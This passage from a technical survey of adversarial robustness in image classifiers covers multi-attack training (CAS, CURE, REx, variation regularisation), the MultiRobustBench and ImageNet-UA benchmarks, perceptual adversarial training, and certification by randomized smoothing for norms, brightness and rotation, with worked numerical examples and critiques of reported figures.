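where N_v counts how often CAS has chosen the attack, R_v is its estimated reward and α is a scaling factor. The square root is largest for attacks that CAS has rarely tried. CAS then picks an attack at random, with higher scores giving higher probabilities.

The reward for choosing an attack combines how fast the model's loss under that attack has been falling with an estimate of how training on it affects the loss under the other attacks on the list. For example, if the loss under fog has fallen since CAS last used fog, CAS divides the credit among the attacks it used in the meantime, in proportion to how often it chose each one.

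Wang and colleagues report that CAS gives better overall robustness than SAT or E-AT and takes little computation. However, its reward favours attacks on which the model is improving, so an attack the model fails to learn to resist tends to get fewer training steps. The maximum objective would instead concentrate on that attack. CAS is therefore better suited to raising average robustness than to withstanding an attacker who picks the most damaging attack on the list.

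### Certificates for several norms

All the accuracies so far were measured against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. Jiang and colleagues instead train models that a computer can prove robust in several norms. Their framework, CURE, builds on interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges of values rather than single values.

Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit in the network computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The computer repeats this calculation through every layer until it has a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the input ranges can alter the answer. The training loss rewards the model for keeping these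 ranges apart:

$$L = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\overline{o}_i - \underline{o}_y}\right)$$

Here o̲_y is the lowest possible score for the right class and o̅ᵢ the highest possible score for another class i.

The ranges are cautious estimates, so they may overlap even when no harmful change exists. CURE therefore follows an earlier method that first searches for an adversarial example, then calculates ranges only for a small box around it. Training this way no longer proves that the model is robust, but a separate verification program checks the finished model over the full perturbation sets.

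CURE can train against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together by adding the two losses, taking the larger, or splitting each batch of images between the norms. Its best versions also train the model to have similar safety margins in both norms. The table gives certified results for CIFAR-10 at radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified in ℓ∞ (%) | Certified in ℓ2 (%) | Certified in all three norms (%) |
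|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| CURE, larger of the two losses | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 16.8 |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| CURE, fine-tuned from ℓ∞ | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 29.3 |

CURE achieves union robustness of 70.5% on MNIST and 29.3% on CIFAR-10. The abstract says it improves union robustness "to" 32.0% and 25.8%, respectively, but the results show that these are gains in percentage points.

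The improvement over training on one norm is large, but the guarantee is narrow. The best certified model classifies only 40.2% of unattacked images correctly, and its ℓ1 radius is one twelfth of that in the measured comparison above. Jiang and colleagues call CURE the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms. That may overstate its novelty, because Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, mention an earlier certified defence by Croce and Hein for unions of norm balls.

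### MultiRobustBench and the 3.30 figure

Designers of multi-attack defences had mostly tested them on small sets of attacks they had chosen themselves. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 CIFAR-10 models on a common list of nine attack types. Three limited the size of the change using the usual norms. The others altered colours, moved pixels slightly, stretched the image elastically, changed its JPEG encoding in two ways, or stayed within a limit on perceived difference. Each type came in 20 strengths, making 180 attacks in total.

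Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist. For a model h and an attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of } h \text{ under } P}{\text{accuracy under } P \text{ of a model trained on } P}$$

The specialist is a ResNet-18 trained on that attack at that strength. A ratio of 100 means the model does as well as the specialist. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over the 180 attacks, and another ranks them by their lowest ratio.

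The highest average ratio was 67.76, and the highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues mistakenly report the second figure as 3.30% robustness on the worst-case attack. It is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, so if the specialist gets 60% of images right, the model gets only about 2% right. Because no specialist can exceed 100%, the model's accuracy on that attack is at most 3.30%, and its union accuracy cannot be higher. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10%, so the benchmark's finding that every model did worse than guessing still holds.

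None of the models had trained on all nine types, so the result is not a fair test of training on the full list. For the leaders on the two rankings, training covered at most 11.6% of the 180 attacks. The model with the best average had trained on three norms with extra data, but one trained only on ℓ2 with a million synthetic images came close, with an average of 65.44. The same three-norm method without extra data scored 63.54, so more data can matter as much as training on more kinds of perturbation. However, extra data did not noticeably improve the lowest ratio.

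Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. No model's average ratio for elastic attacks exceeded 38.48. Longer training, at least with the perceptual limit, raised the overall average but reduced the lowest ratio, mainly because the models became worse at resisting elastic attacks.

It is unclear how much later models have improved on this. RAMP scored 26.1% on six unfamiliar attacks, compared with 24.4% for the maximum objective and 19.1% for training on ℓ∞ alone, but those tests used a different list of attacks and fewer strengths. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness in leading CIFAR-10 models. That result is weak evidence either way because it comes from one independent researcher using his own testing tool, but it gives no reason to think the problem has been solved.

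### What a list leaves out

An attacker can create a perturbation the model wasn't trained on by mixing types that it was trained on. Tramèr and Boneh took models trained with the maximum objective on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations and shifts, and attacked them with a scaled-down combination of the two, for instance half the permitted amount of each. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that, for a linear classifier, robustness to two norm balls also covers such mixtures.

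A list of perturbations must also specify the size of each one, and the choice affects which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. A designer who trains and tests at a single radius may therefore pick a model that does worse than the alternatives against a slightly stronger attack.

Training against more kinds, sizes and mixtures of perturbation takes more compute, and an attacker can still use one that nobody has listed. In their position paper, Dai and colleagues think a single model is unlikely to be reasonably robust to all current and future attacks, and argue that designers should also plan how to update a model quickly after deployment.

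## Attacks not seen in training: the ImageNet-UA benchmark and perceptual adversarial training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests image classifiers on kinds of attack not used in their training. The paper's two main editions, from 2019 and 2023, use different attacks and scores.

### The 2019 edition and the UAR score

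The 2019 edition introduced four attacks that do more than add noise to pixels. Fog and Snow cover parts of a photograph with artificial weather, Gabor overlays striped noise, and JPEG alters the numbers that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. The attacker uses the model's gradients to shape the fog so that it does the most harm, unlike real fog, which forms at random. Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *advex uar*, released code for these four attacks, elastic warping, and attacks under the three usual norms.

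In OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), the researchers recommend testing a model on attacks unlike those in its training. The tester should try a wide range of sizes, up to the largest at which a person can still recognise the object, because a narrow range can reverse the conclusions. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares the model f with specialists that did train on the attack A:

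$$\mathrm{UAR}(A, f) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, f)}{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, f_{A,k})}$$

Here Acc is accuracy under the attack at size εₖ, and f_{A,k} is the specialist for that size. Suppose the specialists get 80%, 60% and 40% of images right at three sizes, and the model gets 60%, 30% and 0%. The UAR is 100 × 90/180, or 50. MultiRobustBench later used a similar comparison but took a separate ratio for each size. In this example, those ratios would average about 42, and the lowest would be 0.

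The main finding was that robustness transfers poorly to attacks not seen in training, and that training can even reduce it. When the researchers trained models on increasingly large ℓ∞ changes, robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks rose at first. With still larger changes, ℓ1 robustness fell while ℓ∞ robustness stayed about the same, so testing only against ℓ∞ attacks would not have revealed the loss.

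### Nineteen attacks and the UA2 score

The 2023 edition has nineteen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues count eighteen as new, including the four from 2019, and adapted the other one, Elastic, from earlier work. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that takes an image x and a list of settings δ, such as the brightness of every snowflake. PGD searches for the most harmful settings within a limit ε, so the perturbation set is

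$$S(x) = \{A(x, \delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The norm limits the settings, not the pixels, so a small δ can change many pixels a lot.

Eight core attacks make up the benchmark. Designers may not use them in building a defence, but may tune it on the other eleven, which include blur, fog, whirlpool-like warping and grey bars across the picture. The defence must also let the attacker compute gradients. The new score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the plain average of the model's accuracies under the core attacks:

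$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

Unlike UAR, it requires no specialists. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet at medium strength, the standard setting. DINOv2 is a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. ConvNeXt is a conventional network, trained here against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

| Attack | What it does | People | DINOv2 | ConvNeXt, ℓ∞-trained |
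|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Overlays rings like wood grain | 91.4 | 39.7 | 47.9 |
| Glitch | Greys the image and shifts colours in horizontal bands | 80.2 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| JPEG | Alters the JPEG encoding | 93.4 | 14.3 | 39.0 |
| Gabor | Overlays striped noise | 93.4 | 29.9 | 12.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 93.0 | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| Pixel | Merges pixels into coarse blocks | 92.6 | 17.2 | 9.7 |
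| Elastic | Warps the image | 92.0 | 42.6 | 23.8 |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 90.0 | 14.2 | 30.2 |
| Average | | about 91 | 27.7 | 22.3 |

People scored 95.4% on unaltered images, so most attacks hardly affected them. Their task was easier than the models', since they chose from a short list of labels in a subset of ImageNet, but that can't explain such a large gap. Glitch is a partial exception, because people called 16% of its images corrupted or ambiguous.

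Average accuracy across attacks can hide near-total failure against one of them. The ConvNeXt model averages 22.3%, but its accuracy is only 2.5% under Kaleidoscope, so its union accuracy can't be higher than 2.5%. For DINOv2, the upper limit on union accuracy is 14.2%.

Optimising the changes matters a great deal. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% and an ℓ2-trained one 43.2%. With optimised settings, the ordinary model fell to 1.6% and the ℓ2-trained one to 13.9%. A test with random fog and snow would therefore have favoured the model that is less robust to optimised attacks.

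### Which training methods helped

The table shows the main comparisons by Kaufmann and colleagues. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Scores are comparable only within each dataset.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, radius 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
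| CIFAR-10 | The same with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, radius 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Meta Noise Generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, radius 4/255, with synthetic images | 92.4 | 51.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2, radius about 19 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual adversarial training | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | The same with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

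PixMix is a data augmentation method, so the designer trains on altered copies of images without computing an attack. It reached only 15.0% on its own, but adding it to ℓ∞ training raised the score by 6 points at a radius of 8/255 and by 7.8 points at 4/255. It also raised clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence.

Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to produce varied noise covering several norms. Kaufmann and colleagues report a rise from 21.4% with the best single-norm training to 51.1% with this method. However, their own results include single-norm models at 39.8%, 41.4% and 45.8%, so the gain over the best of these is about 5 points. Similarly, they report a gain of 3.6 points for perceptual training over the best single-norm model, but the scores in their table differ by only 1.2. Ordinary ℓ∞ training did as well as Meta Noise Generation once they added a set of synthetic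 images a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10.

Larger models and better pretraining also raised UA2 without any adversarial training. In one comparison, the largest ConvNeXt's score rose from 10.6% to 19.1% when its designers changed the pretraining and one type of layer. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary progress in computer vision has made models somewhat more robust to unforeseen attacks.

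DINOv2's leading score of 27.7% may overstate its robustness, however. The model, which was not adversarially trained, kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, but Kaufmann and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% with the stronger algorithms in AutoAttack. The same algorithms lowered the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All eight attacks in UA2 rely on PGD, so a stronger algorithm might well lower DINOv2's UA2 score too. The ranking of ordinary models against adversarially trained ones is therefore less reliable than the ranking among adversarially trained models.

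### A distance computed from a network's signals

ImageNet-UA measures coverage of unforeseen attacks but offers no method for achieving it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed training against every change that a person would fail to notice. These changes include faint noise, slight warping and slight recolouring, but not a printed patch, which people can see.

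Nobody can write down the exact limits of human vision, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated them with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which other researchers had published in 2018. LPIPS feeds both images to a classification network and compares the signals inside it. Each layer of the network covers the image with a grid, and at every grid position several units, called channels, respond to different patterns. The calculation scales the channels at each position so that their squares add up to 1. It then divides each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions and joins all the layers into one long list, φ(x). The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists:

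$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Here ĝₗ(x) stands for the scaled signals in layer l, whose grid is wₗ positions wide and hₗ high.

In a network with one layer, four positions and two channels, an alteration might change the signals at one position from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After scaling, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which lie 0.28 apart. If the other positions stay the same, dividing by √4 gives a distance of 0.14. If all four change in this way, the distance is 0.28.

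The original LPIPS also weights the signals according to human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out, so their distance comes entirely from a network that learned to classify images.

### Finding attacks within the distance

The attacker looks for an image x′ that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies d(x, x′) ≤ ε. PGD is easy to run in an ℓ∞ ball, where a pixel can be clipped back into range in one operation, but the boundary of an LPIPS ball has no simple shape. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two ways to deal with this.

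Perceptual PGD approximates φ near the current image by a linear function with matrix J. It searches for the step δ that raises the loss fastest while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ below a fixed step size, and repeats this from the new image. If a step leaves the permitted set, the algorithm moves the image approximately back to the boundary.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the fixed boundary with a penalty. It maximises

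$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\right)$$

where the loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. If ε is 0.5, an image at distance 0.4 incurs no penalty and one at 0.7 incurs 0.2λ. The algorithm adjusts λ until it finds a harmful image within the limit.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA to generate its training images. It is otherwise ordinary adversarial training, where the perturbation set S(x) contains all images within LPIPS distance ε of x.

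Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100 with five attacks it had not trained on: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, JPEG changes, warping and recolouring. PAT reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. This is strong evidence that the choice of S(x) matters, because all three models used adversarial training and each of the other two had trained on one of the five attacks.

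### Does the distance match human judgement?

To test whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge seven kinds of altered image at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with their answers across all seven. At any given level of visibility, LPA was by far the most damaging attack. This is reassuring about LPIPS, because an attack optimised against a flawed distance might produce changes that people notice easily.

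A correlation across samples is weaker than the assumption behind PAT. The LPIPS distance could be small for two images that look clearly different to a person, and PAT would then train on changes it did not need to cover. The opposite error is worse for security. LPIPS is computed from an ordinary neural network, often AlexNet, an early image classifier, and small pixel changes can greatly alter the signals in such a network. An attacker might therefore find a change that people miss but that produces a large LPIPS distance, and PAT would not have trained on it. Random or typical alterations are unlikely to reveal such a change. A direct test would search for it with gradients and then show the result to people.

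Later measurements show that PAT does not reliably protect a model even inside its own perturbation set. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) list results for CIFAR-10 models trained with AlexNet distances. A model trained at a radius of 1 kept only 9.8% accuracy against LPA at a radius of 0.5, and one trained at 0.5 kept 2.2%. Against Perceptual PGD, the same models kept 26.6% and 16.2%. The inner maximum in the training formula is evidently hard to find in an LPIPS ball, so training on this broader set was less thorough.

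ImageNet-UA shows the other limit of PAT, because most of its attacks make visible changes. PAT's lead over ℓ2 training was 20 points in the original test but 1.2 on ImageNet-UA. These leads are only roughly comparable, since the tests used different radii and the original measured union accuracy while ImageNet-UA measured average accuracy. People could still identify about 91% of the altered images, so visible changes would matter even if LPIPS measured visibility perfectly. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues also criticise the field for concentrating on changes that people cannot see.

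### Source and target threat models

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal tried to explain when training on one set of changes should help against another. They call the set used in training the source threat model, S, and the set available to the attacker the target threat model, T. An attack is foreseen if T lies within S, and unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. By this definition, PAT's tests involved partly foreseen attacks, because the LPIPS set contains many of the changes those attacks can make.

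For any threat model N, let the risk be the average worst-case loss:

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in N(x)} L(f(x'), y) \right]$$

A designer can estimate L_S by attacking the model with the changes used in training, but L_T is the quantity that matters after deployment. The aim is to limit the gap L_T(f) − L_S(f) when T is unknown.

The bound treats the model as a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier g. Suppose that moving the features by one unit changes the output of g by at most σ, and that moving the output by one unit changes the loss by at most ρ. For an image x, let x_T be the most harmful version in T(x) and x_S the most harmful in S(x). Then

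$$L(f(x_T), y) - L(f(x_S), y) \;\le\; \rho\sigma \, \|h(x_T) - h(x_S)\|_2$$

Because S lies inside T, both images belong to T(x). The distance between their features cannot exceed the greatest distance between the features of any two images in T(x). Dai and colleagues call the average of that greatest distance the variation:

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2 \right]$$

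Averaging the inequality over the data gives the bound:

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\sigma \, V(h, T)$$

If no permitted change moves the features far, the loss cannot rise far above the loss measured in training.

The designer still can't calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an expansion function s that never decreases, equals zero at zero and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor under consideration. Reducing the variation on the source then lowers the bound for the target.

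For example, if the feature extractor is linear and T allows twice the ℓ∞ radius of S, every difference between features can at most double, so s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function also exists between different norms if the linear extractor does not respond vastly more to changes in some directions than in others.

### When the bound tells us little

The bound is often too loose to predict anything. In the experiments, h was the whole network, so σ was 1, and for the usual cross-entropy loss ρ is √2. If the variation on the target is 4, the bound allows the loss to rise by about 5.7. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so the bound would not rule out a model that does worse than guessing.

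The expansion function may also not exist. If S contains only the original image, the variation on S is zero for every model, whatever happens on T. More generally, a model's features may change little under faint noise but a lot under coloured polygons, unless the model's structure prevents it. For deep networks, Dai and colleagues have measurements instead of a proof. They calculated the variation of 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each of two sources, ℓ∞ and ℓ2. In all four plotted combinations of source and target, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. Those targets were larger norm balls or unions of two norms, so the plots are little evidence about snow or warping.

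A small gap is also no use if the source loss is high. For example, a model that gives the same output for every image has zero variation and no gap, but it cannot classify anything.

### Variation regularisation

The theory suggests adding the source variation to the training loss. This is variation regularisation (VR):

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2 \right]$$

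For the second term, the training algorithm uses PGD to alter two copies of the image at once, pushing their features as far apart as it can. It then adjusts the weights to bring those features closer together. This term doesn't use the correct label.

The table gives results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "With warping" is the union accuracy under the source attack and small spatial distortions. The last column adds recolouring and larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes.

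| Training | Clean | Source attack | With warping | With all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The same with VR | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| The same with VR | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The improvement against warping is striking because neither model trained on it. But ℓ∞ training with VR lost nearly 10 points of clean accuracy, and the best union accuracy is barely above the 10% expected from guessing on clean images. Stronger penalties generally raised union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy further.

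Dai and colleagues also added VR to PAT. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at two training radii, with an LPA radius of 0.5 throughout. "Four attacks" is the union accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Warping | Four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, radius 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| The same with VR | 85.1 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
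| PAT, radius 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| The same with VR | 72.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

At the smaller radius, VR raised accuracy against warping from 5.8% to 44.9% without changing the perceptual distance or its limit, so PAT's weakness against warping probably came more from incomplete training than from a fault in LPIPS. VR also let the designer use the smaller radius, which kept clean accuracy at 85.1% and left union accuracy only about 3 points below that of ordinary PAT at a radius of 1.

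VR had little effect on PAT's clean accuracy on these CIFAR-10 models. In the ImageNet-100 test by Kaufmann and colleagues, VR raised UA2 by 3.3 points but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%, so the trade-off between clean accuracy and UA2 seems to return on larger images.

### Training for equal performance across attacks

VR needs only one source threat model. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, instead train on several attacks and penalise differences between them. They borrow a method called risk extrapolation (REx) from research on models that must work in new surroundings, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera. Its loss is

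$$L_{\mathrm{REx}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(L_1, \ldots, L_n)$$

where Lᵢ is the model's average loss under attack i. If a model does equally well under all the attacks in training, the reasoning goes, it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

Suppose the losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4, and β is 1. The mean is 1.0 and the variance about 0.99, for a total of 1.99. A model with losses of 0.6, 0.8 and 2.0 has a higher mean, 1.13, but a total of only 1.52. REx can therefore improve results on hard inputs while worsening them on easy ones. To limit this worsening, Ibrahim and colleagues switch on the penalty only after ordinary training on the average loss has levelled off.

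On CIFAR-10, they trained a model on clean images and three attacks. Adding REx reduced clean accuracy from 80.0% to 76.8% but raised accuracy against two unseen attacks, from 4.0% to 31.8% for warping and from 24.5% to 63.5% for recolouring. Against seen and unseen norm attacks together, REx reached a union accuracy of 23.5%, compared with 16.9% for the best model without it. On MNIST, union accuracy was 25.9% with REx and 3.4% for the best model without it, but clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 90.0%.

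These union figures leave out one attack on each dataset, which Ibrahim and colleagues considered too strong to be informative. The REx models were only 5.3% accurate against the omitted attack on CIFAR-10 and 4.0% against the one on MNIST, so including them would have erased most of the reported advantage. Several of the "unseen" attacks also used a norm already used in training, with a new algorithm or a larger perturbation. The results for warping and recolouring are better evidence that the defence extends to kinds of change not used in training, though Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the results guarantee nothing about attacks they did not test.

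### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Progress since then has come partly from training on more varied attacks. This helped RAMP in 2024, and the retrained patch defences in the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, resist some attacks withheld from training. Both were tested only on kinds of attack that the evaluators already had, and the attacks withheld from the patch defences were still patches.

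Dai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when a defence resists one kind of attack, researchers have little understanding of which others it will resist. They also pointed out that even ImageNet-UA's evaluation uses only eight of its attacks, at three strengths, to limit the computation needed on ImageNet.

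## Guarantees for rotation, lighting and learned changes

None of the ImageNet-UA results comes with a certificate. Masking proofs cover patches, and interval calculations cover small changes in several norms. Researchers have adapted randomized smoothing, which began as a defence against small ℓ2 changes, to certify robustness to blur, lighting changes and rotation.

### Turning a vote into a radius

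Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from the votes of an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image x, the computer makes many copies, adds different random noise to each copy and runs f on all of them. The answer is the most common result:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the image. An attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the votes cannot change much.

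Others had proposed the method earlier, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a shift it can withstand. If the winning class has vote share p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the answer, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose σ is 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop" and 10% "yield". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

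The proof uses the least favourable classifier f with these vote shares. With two classes, its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack. An attack of size d then reduces the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.5 reduces it from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 to 50%, where the winner loses its majority. Under the same attack, any other f with these vote shares leaves the winner with at least as large a share.

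The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee robustness over any set larger than this ℓ2 ball. Counting votes on images with noisy pixels is therefore not enough to certify large rotations or brightness changes.

An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.64 is small for an ImageNet image, which contains 150,528 numbers at 224 × 224 pixels. It allows a drastic change to one number, but an attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only 0.4 of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The usual ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet can change every number by four steps, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1.

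### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winner and another 100,000 to estimate a lower bound on its share, which kept the chance of a false certificate for an image to at most 0.1%. The procedure abstains if the lower bound is one half or less. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ.

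Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force the system to abstain by making a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly even.

The table gives the best results on ImageNet for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
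|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37 | 57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19 | 57 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 44 |

A larger radius generally requires more noise, which hides details that f needs. Designers therefore train f on noisy images, and some later designs remove the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to f.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified defences, explain why a statistical guarantee is attractive despite this drawback. Exact verification takes too long for large networks, while faster deterministic methods often give bounds too loose to be useful. In their comparison of certificates for norm-bounded changes, only methods based on smoothing scaled to full-size ImageNet.

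### Adding noise to the brightness instead of the pixels

An attacker who may brighten an image by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change it by about 155 in ℓ2 distance, far more than any radius in the table. But the attacker controls only one number, the amount of brightening, so *TSS* (Transformation-Specific Smoothing; Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to that number instead of to every pixel.

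The defender makes many copies of the incoming image, brightens or darkens each by a random amount and takes the vote. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening once by 0.3. Applying random brightness changes to the attacked image is therefore the same as applying them to the original, with the changes centred on the attacker's value instead of zero. This is the same shifted cloud as before, in one dimension instead of 150,528. With a noise level of 0.4 and a vote share of 90%, the certified range is 0.4 × 1.28, or about 0.51 in either direction.

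The method depends on two changes combining into one. Li, Weber and colleagues call a transformation φ resolvable if, for any two settings α and β, a single setting γ gives the same result:

$$\phi(\phi(x, \alpha), \beta) = \phi(x, \gamma)$$

where γ depends on α and β in a sufficiently regular way. Gaussian blur qualifies, because blurring with a squared radius of 4 and then of 9 equals blurring once with 13. Since blur can only be added, noise drawn from an exponential distribution, which is never negative, gives larger certified ranges than the usual bell curve.

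Changing contrast multiplies every pixel by a factor, which also multiplies any earlier brightness change. Contrast and brightness together are still resolvable, but their settings do not simply add up, so the certified range for brightness depends on the contrast.

### Why rotation is harder

Rotation moves pixels to positions between the points of the image grid, and the computer fills in each grid point by averaging its neighbours. A single row of pixels shows the problem. If the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 moves half a pixel to the right, averaging gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Another half-step gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, but one full step would have given 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. In the same way, two rotations by 15° do not produce exactly the same picture as one by 30°, so rotation is not resolvable. (TSS avoids the problem for sideways shifts by rounding them to whole pixels.)

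To certify every angle between −30° and 30°, TSS goes back to pixel noise:

1. It rotates the image to many closely spaced angles in the range.
2. It classifies each rotated image by ordinary smoothing, which gives an ℓ2 radius around that image.
3. It calculates how far, in ℓ2, the image at any intermediate angle can be from the nearest rotated image in the list.
4. If every rotated image gets the right label and this distance is smaller than the smallest radius, the answer is right for the whole range.

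In symbols, with α₁, …, α_N as the chosen angles and R as the smallest radius, the condition is

$$\max_{\alpha} \min_i \|\phi(x, \alpha) - \phi(x, \alpha_i)\|_2 < R$$

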